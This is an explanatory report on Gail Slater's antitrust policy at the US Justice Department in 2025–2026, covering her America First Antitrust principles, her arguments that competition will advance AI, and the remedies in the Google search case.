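# Gail Slater's approach to AI and Big Tech at the US Justice Department, 2025–2026

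## Slater's office and the meaning of America First Antitrust

Gail Slater, an Irish-born American lawyer, headed the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department from March 12, 2025 until her abrupt departure on February 12, 2026. Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, forbids companies from fixing prices together, winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, or merging when that may substantially lessen competition. It does not forbid a monopoly earned with a better product. Slater inherited lawsuits accusing Google, Apple and Visa of illegal monopolization, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump's DOJ Antitrust Chief Gail Slater Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025). She argued that conservatives should want such lawsuits to succeed. Her policy, which she called America First Antitrust, was to enforce existing law vigorously, and she justified it with conservative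 ideas about liberty, legal text and the dangers of regulation. She later based her arguments about AI on the same ideas.

### What the Antitrust Division can and cannot do

The Division mainly enforces the Sherman Act of 1890, which covers monopolization and agreements that restrain trade, and the Clayton Act of 1914, which covers mergers, among other things. To establish that a company has broken either law, the Division must sue in a federal district court, where it bears the burden of proof and the judge owes its views no deference, according to the Department of Justice's *Template pursuant to Section 3(a) of the Framework on Competition Agency Procedures* (2018). If the Division wins, the judge also decides the remedy, which may be structural (selling off part of the business) or behavioral (changing how the company acts).

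The Antitrust Division shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency led by commissioners. The two consult before either opens an investigation, and only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, as the FTC's *The Federal Government* explains. Both agencies handle technology, so the Division had the Google and Apple cases while the FTC was suing Meta. In fiscal year 2020, each agency reviewed the same number of deals involving internet providers, web portals and data processing, according to the Government Accountability Office's *DOJ and FTC Jurisdictions Overlap, but Conflicts are Infrequent* (2023).

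Unlike the Division, the FTC can try a case before its own administrative law judge, with an appeal to the commissioners before any outside court hears the matter, and can write binding rules against unfair or deceptive practices (FTC, 2025). The Division comes closest to rulemaking when it concurs in the FTC's rules on merger filings, or when the two agencies publish merger guidelines, which explain how they read the law but don't bind courts. The journalist Sohrab Ahmari (2025), who interviewed Slater for the magazine *UnHerd*, counted rulemaking power among the differences between her and Lina Khan, the Biden-era FTC chair, who used it aggressively. To act on her views about technology platforms, Slater had to prove a case against each defendant in court.

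### Career and confirmation

Slater had worked in both government and the technology industry. She spent a decade at the FTC, first as a trial attorney on mergers and then as an adviser to Commissioner Julie Brill, according to McGuireWoods' *Trump's DOJ Antitrust Head Gets to Work*. She then joined the Internet Association, a lobby whose members had included Google, Meta and Amazon. In the first Trump White House she handled technology and telecommunications policy. She later worked for the media company Fox and the streaming company Roku, and then for then-Senator JD Vance, who thought Khan had done "a pretty good job" against Big Tech. In *Questions for the Record* (Slater, 2025), her written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a senator asked about conflicts of interest from her Internet Association years. Slater said only that she would consult the department's ethics officials.

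The Senate confirmed Slater by 78 votes to 19 on March 11, 2025. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Vote on Slater Nomination* (2025) shows that Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz both voted for her. Rand Paul was the only Republican to vote no. Few people start that job with so much goodwill from both parties, but the parties did not necessarily want the same things from her.

### Liberty against public and private power

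Slater gave her first formal speech in office on April 28, 2025, at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana. *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement* began with the Studebaker car factory that closed in nearby South Bend in 1963. She blamed the decline of such towns partly on free trade and immigration policy, and partly on Washington, which had "underenforced" the antitrust laws for decades. She said her policy would protect forgotten consumers and workers, as well as small businesses, from family farms to "Little Tech", the start-ups and smaller firms that compete with Big Tech or depend on it. She then gave three principles.

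The first was individual liberty. Slater reasoned that people direct their own lives by choosing what to buy, where to work and what to build, and that a monopoly takes those choices away whether a king or a company holds it. She traced the idea from the Boston Tea Party, partly a protest against the East India Company's monopoly, through the Grangers, Midwestern farmers who organized against the railroads in the 1860s and 1870s, to Senator John Sherman, who compared the monopolists of his day to kings. Borrowing two labels from Ahmari, she said that conservatives already fear "Tyranny.gov", meaning coercion by the state, and should fear "Tyranny.com" as well.

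Online platforms were Slater's main example of Tyranny.com. Like older monopolists, they can raise prices and exclude competitors, but she said they also control the flow of commerce and communication, and with it how news spreads and how candidates win elections. This political claim needs a legal basis, since the Sherman Act does not mention speech and many platforms charge their users nothing. Slater had supplied one in her written answers to senators. Courts judge antitrust cases by consumer welfare, and she argued that this standard covers every part of a bargain that competition improves, including quality. For a free service, the bargain includes privacy, the "moderation (or censorship)" of users' speech, and exposure to addictive algorithms. On this reading, removing a post does not break antitrust law, but shutting out rivals may, because it leaves users with nowhere better to go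 if they dislike how the platform treats them. The theory is coherent but hard to prove, because the Division would have to show that the lost competition made moderation worse, and users disagree about what worse moderation is.

Critics objected to Slater's comparison of today's dominant firms with the East India Company. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Trump's 'America First Antitrust' Policy Will Put America Last*, quoted the economist Brian Albrecht, who found it "very strange" to compare them with a government-granted monopoly. Ethan Yang of the American Institute for Economic Research added that most of these firms rose through enterprise, while the East India Company had a royal charter to keep others out. Slater had drawn that distinction herself, arguing that private monopolies arrived later and did similar harm. Firms that rise through enterprise can also break the law to stay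 dominant, and by the time she spoke, federal judges had found that Google had done so in search and in parts of the advertising technology market. Still, the word "tyranny" blurs a legal difference, because anyone may start a rival search engine today, whereas the law barred rival tea importers in 1773.

Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, made a simpler complaint about the same principle. In *The Big Things Gail Slater Omitted in Her Notre Dame Speech*, he wrote that Slater had described at length what globalization did to South Bend but had not said what harm technology companies do. He put Google's contribution to Indiana's economy in 2024 at $6.3 billion, noted that search had kept improving and that AI products now compete with it, and urged her to settle the Google cases. He was right that the speech did not identify the harm, but his figures do not show whether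 there is any. They measure what Google's products are worth to Indiana businesses, while an antitrust case depends on what those businesses would have had if Google had faced more competition.

The warmest response to the liberty principle came from the left. In *Open Markets Responds to AAG Gail Slater's Speech*, Barry Lynn, who directs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, said he was "deeply encouraged" by Slater's promise to protect people from both kinds of tyranny. But he also applied the principle to her own government. President Trump had just fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and Lynn said his group could have no faith in the administration's antitrust agenda until it reversed the firings. Slater, who later warned of Tyranny.gov, had avoided this subject at her confirmation. Asked whether a president may legally remove a commissioner without cause, she replied that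 she had not had occasion to consider the constitutional question.

### Text and precedent, old and new

Slater's second principle was that antitrust agencies should enforce the laws Congress passed, "not the laws they wish Congress had passed." The Sherman Act took phrases such as "restraint of trade" from English and American common law, and she wanted to read them as lawyers would have in 1890. She also wanted to follow Supreme Court decisions until the Court itself overruled them, even where economists had since changed their views.

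The Supreme Court's leading merger decisions date from the 1960s and early 1970s, and they are stricter about rising concentration than most later enforcement was. If the Antitrust Division treats those decisions as good law, it can challenge more deals, including deals by technology companies. In *Justice Department Introduces 'America First Antitrust' Policy* (2025), Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, predicted that the department would feel free to rely on older precedents that economics had not "displaced". Slater said she had an open mind about how much weight old and new cases should each carry.

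She used the same method to argue that the statute protects competition for labor as well as for goods, because common-law judges had condemned agreements that kept people from practicing a trade. Her example was a Las Vegas case in which a jury had just convicted a man of conspiring for three years to cap the wages of home healthcare nurses.

Reason disputed the history. Albrecht said that most labor antitrust dates from the last 15 years, and Yang said that labor markets are hard to define, which makes harm to competition hard to measure. Yang's point is stronger. How often prosecutors have used a law is weak evidence of what it covers, but a case against a dominant employer can fail if the Division cannot identify the other jobs the workers could have taken. An outright agreement to fix wages is easier to challenge because the agreement itself is the offense. Steidler, who sharply criticized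 the first principle, wrote "Amen to that" about this one, which he read as a veiled rebuke to Khan.

### The scalpel and the sledgehammer

Slater's third principle was to prefer litigation over regulation. "Antitrust is a scalpel," she said, "and regulation is a sledgehammer." An antitrust order binds only a company that has broken the law, and only until competition recovers. Ex ante regulation binds a whole industry in advance, including companies that have done nothing wrong, and tends to be permanent.

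She gave two further reasons. The first was that concentrated markets invite regulation. Her example was the banks that had grown "too big to fail" before the crash of 2008 and then faced many new rules. The government might have needed fewer of those rules if antitrust enforcers had kept the markets competitive. The second was that large companies can capture regulation by lobbying for rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Robert Jackson, who held her job in the 1930s, had called antitrust enforcement "the lowest degree of government control that business can expect," and Slater adopted the line.

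For platforms, this means suing Google rather than writing a code of conduct for every search engine. Slater's principal deputy, Roger Alford, went further in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Roger Alford* (2025). He said that Google's exclusionary conduct had made it a "regulatory czar" of search and advertising technology, and that suing it was therefore itself a kind of deregulation.

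The scalpel image fits some remedies better than others. Ahmari reported that in the search case the Division wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, end its deals to be the default search engine on other companies' products, and license data to competitors. Selling Chrome is a one-time step, but a duty to license data is closer to regulation of a single firm, because somebody has to decide, for years, which competitors qualify and what they get.

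Slater also had the Division target regulation directly, launching the Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force on March 27, 2025 to ask the public which state and federal rules keep competitors out. The announcement, *Justice Department Launches Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force*, lists five areas of special interest: housing, transportation, food and agriculture, healthcare, and energy. Technology is not among them, though data centers appear in a list of energy users. The public submitted more than 400 responses. Alford singled out state laws that require hospitals to seek permission before adding beds, and licensing rules that stop doctors from treating patients by video across state lines.

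The task force could not repeal any of this itself, but it could advise other agencies, comment on bills when state legislators asked, and file briefs in private lawsuits. An executive order of April 9 also provided for a joint list of regulations for the White House budget office, and in September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent the office a report that recommended deleting or changing more than 125 regulations. Abbott thought this deregulatory effort was perhaps the most significant part of the policy.

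Steidler welcomed the third principle too. Reason did not, and this was its strongest criticism. Slater had warned that companies capture regulators, and Albrecht answered that for much of its history antitrust was also a tool for helping competitors. Yang conceded that lawsuits may be harder to capture than rules but called them "highly ideological and partisan," since agency leaders who take orders from the president can start them at will. Judges can block a bad case, as Slater could reply, but they cannot make the Division bring a good one or stop it from dropping one as a favor. Slater had told senators that the Division answers to the president and that its head is not one of the president's "personal lawyers," but her doctrine does not cover what happens when those two statements conflict.

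### Law enforcement as a program for workers and small firms

Slater said antitrust is law enforcement and not regulation, but in the same speech she promised to take the side of workers, farmers and Little Tech. The two statements are in tension because a prosecutor is not supposed to take sides in the market.

In some cases the tension disappears. The Las Vegas nurses were the victims of the crime, so enforcing the law also helped them. Enforcement also helps a start-up that a monopolist has illegally shut out, although it gives the start-up only a chance to compete and doesn't guarantee its survival. Slater accepted this limit when she told Senator John Cornyn in writing that remedies should "restore competition rather than pick the winners and losers." She also promised to follow the legal distinction between protecting competition and protecting competitors.

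Slater could also choose what to investigate, since no agency can investigate everything. She told senators that she would give priority to industries that affect daily life, naming agriculture, healthcare and technology. That is a legitimate policy choice, provided that the Division sues only over violations it can prove.

A merger can cause real harm without breaking antitrust law. For example, two merging companies might close a duplicate office while plenty of other employers still compete for the staff. People lose their jobs, but competition for their labor hardly changes. According to Ahmari, Slater lamented that earlier enforcers had ignored whether a merger would eliminate jobs. If she meant that layoffs alone could count against a deal, she was asking for a law that Congress has not passed, which her second principle rules out. If she meant only that a merger can leave workers with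 fewer employers bidding for them, existing law supported her. Her written answers suggest the narrower reading. She told Senator Thom Tillis that merger decisions should consider other conduct only where it bears on competition.

The same limit applies to small firms: a family business that loses customers to a larger and cheaper rival has no antitrust claim for that reason alone, even if it belongs among the forgotten. America First Antitrust can be both law enforcement and a program for workers and small firms, but only if the Division uses the program to choose where to look and bases its decisions about whom to sue on the statute. That leaves out many of the people Slater was speaking for, and at Notre Dame the closest she came to telling them so was her remark that antitrust is "not a cure-all".

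## Her argument that competition will advance AI

Slater applied this doctrine to AI in two speeches in September 2025. In *Unleashing Innovation the American Way* (Slater, 2025), given at Georgetown University's law school on September 16, she used the history of technology monopolies to argue that antitrust remedies would help the United States win the AI race. Two days later, in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, given at a Fordham University conference, she discussed the markets that supply AI. Her argument has five premises: past remedies released innovation; national champions (dominant firms that a government protects so they can compete abroad) slow a country down; control of key inputs can shut out AI rivals; competition protects against ideological bias in AI; and lawsuits are better than regulation for a young industry.

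### What past remedies did for innovation

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephone service, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, but in a 1956 settlement AT&T kept Western Electric, agreed to license its patents, and promised to stay out of every business except telecommunications. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, and Slater credited the settlement with the growth of Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Intel. According to her, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore said the settlement allowed the semiconductor industry "to really get started".

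Slater cited *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020). The figures below come from an earlier working paper of the same title (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The settlement made 7,820 patents free to use, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. New patents must cite the older ones they build on, so the researchers counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, the Bell patents received 17% more than they otherwise would have. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Three large firms that already had licensing deals with Bell, and so gained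 nothing from the settlement, did not cite its patents more.

This is good evidence for Slater's first premise, with one large exception. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telephone equipment, the market the government had sued over. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The researchers concluded that compulsory licensing does not end this kind of exclusion without a structural remedy. If AI markets work the same way, access to a dominant company's technology will help firms in other lines of business most, and will help direct rivals least if they have to reach customers through that company.

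The timing also complicates Slater's account. Bell began licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952, four years before the settlement, because the pending lawsuit made its managers wary of seeming to exploit their market power. Thirty companies each paid a $25,000 advance. Citations to the transistor patents rose from 1953 and did not jump in 1956, when royalties fell to zero. In the passage the researchers quote, Moore credited the lawsuit filed in 1949, not the settlement. So antitrust may well have spread the transistor, but through the threat of losing in court. Even that is uncertain, since at least one senior Bell engineer favored sharing the technology to learn from what others did with it.

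On his blog, the economist Arnold Kling quoted a more general objection that almost any mass release of patents would help later inventors, but patents exist to pay for earlier inventions. Bell still patented only slightly less than the growth of other companies would predict. But Bell was a regulated monopoly that earned a set return on its investments, and it could still charge royalties on later patents. An AI developer has no guaranteed return, so a similar order might discourage it more.

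Slater's second example was the breakup of the Bell System, which took effect in 1984 and separated the local telephone companies from the rest of AT&T. She told the story of Thomas Carter, a rancher who in 1959 began selling a device that linked a two-way radio to the telephone network. AT&T fought for years to keep it off the network, and Slater asked how many other inventors had never tried. Another study she cited, Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), suggests there were many. It compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which Bell had not. Patenting had followed nearly the same trend in both groups before 1982 (ProMarket, 2023), but then rose by 19% in Bell's fields relative to the others, or about 1,065 patents a year. Bell's successor companies patented 24% less but produced as many top inventions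 as before. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches.

The breakup succeeded in telephone equipment, where free patents had failed. By 1986 the local companies were buying 58% of their equipment from Western Electric, down from 92% in 1982. This is the best evidence in either speech, and it favors structural remedies, but it comes from one case because courts have broken up so few monopolists. For comparison, Watzinger and Schnitzer studied the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil and found that oil-related patenting rose by about 15%.

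Slater's third example, the Microsoft settlement, most closely resembles today's disputes but has the least evidence. After a court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, a 2002 decree required it to disclose the technical interfaces that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows. The decree also limited how far Microsoft could favor its own products. Slater argued that without it, Microsoft could have choked off the young Google or kept Apple's iTunes from supporting the iPhone. She may be right, since Google and Apple did grow after the decree, but she offered no comparison like those in the Bell studies to show how they would have done without it.

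### National champions and the Cold War

Slater said at Georgetown that China thinks it can win the technology race with "centralized control and the promotion of national champion monopolists." As a counterexample, she cited AT&T, which had opposed its breakup partly on the ground that the country needed a strong national telephone company to prevail over the Soviet Union. Her point was that the United States broke up the company and still won the Cold War.

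AT&T's prediction was wrong, but the Cold War still isn't a good test of national champions. The Bell System wasn't broken up until 1984, so the United States had a national telephone monopoly for most of the Cold War. And the Soviet Union planned nearly its whole economy, which is very different from protecting one company in a market economy.

The two AT&T cases are a better test, because the Defense Department intervened in both. The military depended on Bell Labs, which had helped to develop radar in the Second World War and ran a nuclear weapons laboratory afterward. In the 1950s the Secretary of Defense wrote that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation", and the government let AT&T keep it. The department objected again in the early 1980s, but William Baxter, then head of the Antitrust Division, insisted on a breakup. Protecting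 AT&T had kept competitors out of telephone equipment, and innovation in Bell's fields rose once the protection ended. Slater could have made more of this evidence, although the patent counts cannot show whether the breakup harmed the military.

The argument for national champions in AI is that a developer has to pay for chips, data centers and training before it earns anything from a new model, and a larger company can spread those costs over more customers. If antitrust remedies divided American revenue among many small firms while China backed a few large ones, perhaps no American firm could afford a leading model. An order to share technology might also help Chinese competitors.

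This is a reason to want large companies, and antitrust law does not forbid size. It doesn't by itself justify protecting one of them from the others, since several American companies could each be big enough to train leading models and still compete. Slater wanted remedies that would open markets to Little Tech and also give Big Tech reasons to "innovate rather than exclude." Competition and scale would conflict if leading models grew so expensive that the country could support only one or two developers, and her historical examples don't help much in choosing between the two goals.

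### How control of inputs could shut out AI rivals

At Fordham, Slater described AI as a stack of layers. Infrastructure, such as chips and data centers, is at the bottom. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, are in the middle, and applications are on top. A company that is strong in one layer can use that strength to weaken rivals in another. For example, a cloud provider with its own model could deny computing power to a competing developer, or a phone maker could make its own assistant the only one that works properly on its phones. Slater said the Division would look for such conduct, which blocks rivals' access to inputs or customers.

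She saw open models as one way around such a blockage. A start-up that can download a model's trained parameters does not have to train its own or depend on a supplier that might raise prices or cut it off. But she added that a model is not "truly open-source" if a single vendor maintains it alone and imposes restrictions on its users. This condition is demanding because most open-weight models come from one company, which chooses the license and decides whether to publish the next version. A start-up could build on a free model and then find that its successor is closed. Open models also leave the bottom layer unchanged, because start-ups still need chips to run them.

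Slater gave most attention to data. She described a feedback loop in which a product with more users collects more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Suppose two equally good AI assistants have 60 and 40 users, and each user makes ten corrections a month that the developer can learn from. The larger service collects 600 corrections a month and the smaller one 400. If the larger service therefore improves faster, and a tenth of the smaller one's remaining users switch to it each month, after a year the smaller one has 11 users and the larger one collects nearly eight times as much data.

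The loop works only if extra data keeps improving the product. Suppose a developer learns nothing new after the first 300 corrections in a month. Both services pass 300 from the start, so they stay equally good and nobody has a reason to switch. A third service with 20 users would get fewer than 300, and access to its rivals' data would help it a lot.

The question is how soon more data stops helping. In web search, a federal judge found that Google's greater volume of queries had improved its product and lowered its costs. Slater said there was "every indication" that the effect would be much bigger in AI, but she gave no evidence for the comparison, and OpenAI is a counterexample. It did not have Google's store of search data when it released ChatGPT in 2022, yet it built a serious competitor to Google. Developers first train language models on large amounts of text, much of it public,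 so a newcomer can start without any users.

She replied that public text is finite, so private data becomes more valuable as developers use up the public supply. She also cited the judge's finding in the search case that AI products also need a good search index, which Google has and newer companies mostly lack. The second reply is stronger because it rests on a court's finding, which was one reason for the data-sharing order against Google, but it concerns only one input and one company. A feedback loop is also lawful in itself, so the Division would have to prove that a company with one had also shut out rivals.

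Demand for data could also drive mergers. Slater expected companies to buy businesses that hold sensitive data, such as health records, and warned that some buyers might want the data mainly to keep it from their rivals. A hypothetical AI developer could buy the largest supplier of hospital software, then stop licensing the supplier's records to competing makers of diagnostic tools. The deal would not remove a direct competitor, but it could weaken every rival that depended on those records. The harm would be much smaller if those rivals could get equally good records elsewhere, and the two sides in court would argue mostly about whether they could.

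Finally, Slater warned that monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for withholding data or for refusing to let their products work with other companies' products. A phone maker might cite privacy to block a rival's assistant from reading a user's calendar while letting its own assistant read it. That double standard would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of a pretext, since the phone maker may know how its own assistant handles the data but not how the rival's does. Slater called for close scrutiny of such claims but didn't say how to tell a pretext from a real concern. She particularly needs a way to do so because she treats privacy as part of the quality of a free service.

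### Whether more suppliers yield more viewpoints

Slater's fourth premise extends her concern about online speech to AI. A foundation model can carry its developer's preferences into every product built on it, and she thought the best protection was to give consumers a choice of systems. She pointed to a legal theory the Division had set out that July in the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), filed in a private lawsuit.

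The plaintiffs included several online publishers and Children's Health Defense, a group that Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., used to chair. They accused the Washington Post, the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press of agreeing with the large platforms to exclude publishers who challenged their reporting on COVID-19 and US politics. The news organizations replied that they had only shared information about harmful disinformation and that each platform had made its own decisions. They also argued that suppressing competition in the marketplace of ideas is not an injury that antitrust law recognizes.

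The Division contested only that last argument and took no position on the facts. It argued that news organizations compete on the quality and variety of what they publish as well as on price, so an agreement to suppress rival viewpoints can restrain trade just as an agreement on prices can. It proposed a brief review for agreements that simply fix a feature of the product, and a fuller weighing of benefits and harms for agreements on industry standards. When the Justice Department (2025) announced the filing, Slater said the antitrust laws protect free markets, "including the marketplace of ideas."

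In *Antitrust and Collusion on Regulating Misinformation*, the lawyers Sperry and Gilman (2025) accepted that antitrust law covers quality and thought that alleging an agreement among competitors was probably the best route for such a case. But they rejected the assumption that excluding some voices makes a news service worse. They argued that nearly everyone prefers more privacy to less, whereas readers disagree about which posts a platform should remove, so a court has no common measure of quality. The filing relied on a 1945 Supreme Court decision against the Associated Press, but Sperry and Gilman noted that the order in that case did not make the AP or its members publish anything they thought unfit. Another critic warned in Truth on the Market's *Truth Cartels?* that the theory would turn the Sherman Act into a tool for settling ideological disputes.

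The theory also applies only partly to AI. The lawsuit concerned an alleged agreement, whereas the bias that Slater described at Fordham comes from one developer's decisions about its own model. A developer needs no agreement to slant its model, and the slant alone would not break antitrust law. The Division could act only if the developer also kept competing models out of the market. Even then, a plaintiff would have to show that reduced competition caused its losses, and courts enforce that requirement. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's X accused advertisers of boycotting it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), she ruled that X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if its revenue had fallen.

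Even if enforcement does bring in more suppliers, they may not offer more viewpoints until there are enough of them. Suppose 70 users want an assistant with one outlook, 20 want another, and suppliers with the same outlook split its users equally. The first three suppliers will all serve the majority, because even a third of 70 is more than 20. A fourth would do better by serving the minority. A single company with two products might offer both outlooks sooner, because it gains nothing by competing with itself, but it could also withdraw one at any time.

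The variety of outlooks also depends on whether the suppliers are independent. Ten applications that run on one foundation model may share its slant, so the number of separately trained models is a better guide to variety than the number of products. Open-weight models help because developers can retrain them to behave differently. Slater's premise is plausible under these conditions, but competing companies will offer the outlooks people will pay for, which may not be balanced or accurate.

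### Lawsuits in a fast-moving market

For her last premise, Slater returned to the contrast between the scalpel and the sledgehammer. She added that early rules are especially harmful in a young industry because they can steer all of it in one direction before anyone knows which is best. She said timely lawsuits could make such rules unnecessary.

Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that lawsuits, which are slow and come after the fact, cannot keep pace with fast-moving technology markets. Baer led the Antitrust Division under President Obama, and Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications.

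Slater's own examples show how slowly antitrust cases can move. The second AT&T case took ten years from complaint to breakup, and the first took seven and left the equipment market closed. The department filed its search case against Google in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the remedies decision came in September 2025. By her account, Google had by then illegally monopolized search for more than a decade. Google said it would appeal, Jody Godoy reported for Reuters, and an appeal meant further delay.

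Slater has two good answers, both from the history of AT&T. First, a lawsuit can change a company's behavior long before judgment, as when Bell licensed the transistor while its case was still pending. Second, regulation was also slow. Watzinger and Schnitzer wrote that the FCC had spent more than 60 years trying to open Bell's markets with rules about its conduct, and that the breakup increased innovation more than those rules had. Still, lawsuits and regulation were never as separate as Slater made them sound. She acknowledged that getting Carter's device onto the network took both FCC action and private litigation, and the breakup decree also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access.

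Her account of data makes the timing problem worse. In the example of the two assistants, the smaller one loses almost three-quarters of its users in a year. If AI markets tip that fast, a judgment five years later will come after most rivals have gone, which strengthens the case for some rules in advance. If they tip slowly or not at all, lawsuits have time to work, but the data loop is less of a threat than she said. Merger review avoids part of this problem, because the Division can sue to stop a deal before it closes, but it does nothing about a company that becomes dominant without buying anyone.

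## What continued from Jonathan Kanter's tenure and what changed

Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division under President Biden, had already made much of the argument about AI that Slater later made in lawsuits she inherited from him. She changed its emphasis somewhat and continued to ask courts to break up Google. Merger policy changed more, as the Division resumed settling cases of the kind Kanter preferred to take to trial.

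### What each enforcer said about AI

In a 2024 speech at Stanford, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks at the Promoting Competition*, Kanter cited the breakups of Standard Oil and the Bell System and the case against Microsoft. He concluded, as Slater did a year later, that antitrust enforcement during a technological change makes room for new companies. He also warned that AI needs so much data and computing power that dominant firms start with a large advantage.

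Kanter also worried about the people whose work AI developers use, whom Slater's two AI speeches leave out. A company that is almost the only buyer of something has monopsony power, meaning it can push down the price it pays. Kanter thought AI companies could have this power over writers, artists and journalists "on levels we have never seen before", and that people would create less if nobody paid them. He included patients whose health records go into medical models. Slater discussed health records too, but as an input that a developer might keep from its rivals.

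Whether competition among developers helps creators depends partly on copyright law. Suppose five developers want a newspaper's archive. If the law requires a license, they have to bid against each other, and the newspaper earns more than it would from a single buyer. If they can legally train on the archive without paying, the newspaper earns nothing from any of them. Kanter allowed for this when he said that competition has to work together with intellectual property law. Slater's doctrine could include his concern, since she held that the Sherman Act protects people who sell their labor, so her omission of it looks like a choice of priorities.

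Slater added arguments about the ideological bias of AI models, the value of open models, and the case against early regulation, though Kanter had expressed some similar ideas. The law firm Steptoe noted that he told the Senate in 2021 that anticompetitive harm may include "loss of competition in the marketplace of ideas". He had also said in an interview, "I don't view us as regulators." But Steptoe considered Slater's focus on the suppression of content a departure, because few people had seen that as central to enforcement under Biden.

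Neither Kanter nor Slater sued over the market for foundation models. The case over Google's search engine was the closest either came to applying these views in court.

### The search case across three administrations

The first Trump administration sued Google in October 2020, and Kanter's Division took the case to trial in the fall of 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. He found that Google had paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default on their products, under contracts that covered about half of all US searches. Those contracts kept rivals from getting the users, and so the data, they needed to improve.

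In November 2024 Kanter's Division asked Mehta to make Google stop the payments, share data with competitors, and sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. The department dropped the demand to sell the AI stakes on March 7, 2025, five days before Slater took office, and asked instead for advance notice of new investments. According to the department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered since November showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space".

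In February, one AI company had told the court that a forced sale of Google's stake would lower the company's market value and make it harder to develop new products, which would strengthen its much larger rivals, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). This objection is serious because a remedy meant to weaken Google's hold on AI could have weakened one of Google's competitors. MacCarthy (2025), in *Trump's Antitrust Agencies Stay the Course in the First 100 Days*, attributed the retreat to the Division "under Slater", but she had not yet arrived. She also hadn't made the decision to keep asking for the sale of Chrome, though she defended it.

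On April 21, 2025, just before the Google remedies trial opened, Slater said in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks Before Opening Arguments* that without a remedy Google would control much of the internet for the next decade, including new technologies such as AI. She added that the administration wanted to advance AI and that "nothing will advance AI faster than an open and competitive marketplace". This became the main argument of her speeches that September.

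According to Bloomberg Government's *Google, DOJ Go Back to Court to Fight Over Search Monopoly* (2025), the department's lawyer David Dahlquist argued in court that generative AI is another way to reach search, that Google's search monopoly was already helping it improve its AI products, and that Google was paying Samsung an "enormous" sum to install its Gemini assistant on phones. On this view, Google was about to repeat in AI what it had done in search. Google's lawyer, John Schmidtlein, replied that AI start-ups needed no help with distribution, since "ChatGPT is doing just fine without any of the remedies in this case".

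Mehta agreed with each side in part. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, noted that no witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness on remedies focused on it. He decided that the remedies should also keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI. But he found the AI market "highly competitive", with many new entrants and plenty of capital. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and that Gemini had 7%.

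Those findings count against Slater's prediction, because AI had advanced quickly while Google still had its search monopoly, but they do not refute it. Her prediction was about the next decade, and Google had the money to buy the best positions on phones for its assistant, as it had done for its search engine. Mehta also found that Google's AI summaries had increased searches on Google by 1.5 to 2%, so AI was helping the company as well as threatening it.

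### What Google has to share, and what it may keep

Mehta announced his remedies on September 2, 2025, and entered the final judgment that December. The government got more of what it wanted on data and AI contracts than on anything else.

| What the government asked for | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome, and of the Android operating system if other remedies failed | Refused |
| An end to payments for making Google's search engine the default | Google may pay, but not for exclusivity and for no more than a year at a time |
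| Search index, user data and advertising data for competitors | Some index and user data, but no advertising data |
| Google's search results for competitors to use for 10 years | Five-year licenses on ordinary commercial terms |
| Advance notice of AI investments | Refused |
| A way for publishers to keep their content out of Google's AI | Refused |
| A ban on favoring Google's own products | Refused |

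The index is Google's database of web pages. The user data, which Google uses to improve its rankings, includes which results people click and how long they hover over a link. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that a competitor may also show Google's search results while it builds its own system, but for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year.

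To qualify, a company has to meet data-security standards, pose no risk to national security and show every year that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no trouble doing so. An AI developer can therefore get data from Google that it could not easily collect itself, which is the kind of help it would need under Slater's account of data feedback loops. On the day of her Fordham speech, she said the remedies set a "foundation" for AI, according to *DOJ's Slater Says Google Search Fixes Set AI 'Foundation'* (Koenig, 2025).

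It is uncertain how much the data sharing will help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, said that Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as the next one, and warned that Mehta had cut back the data-sharing proposals so much that they might not work.

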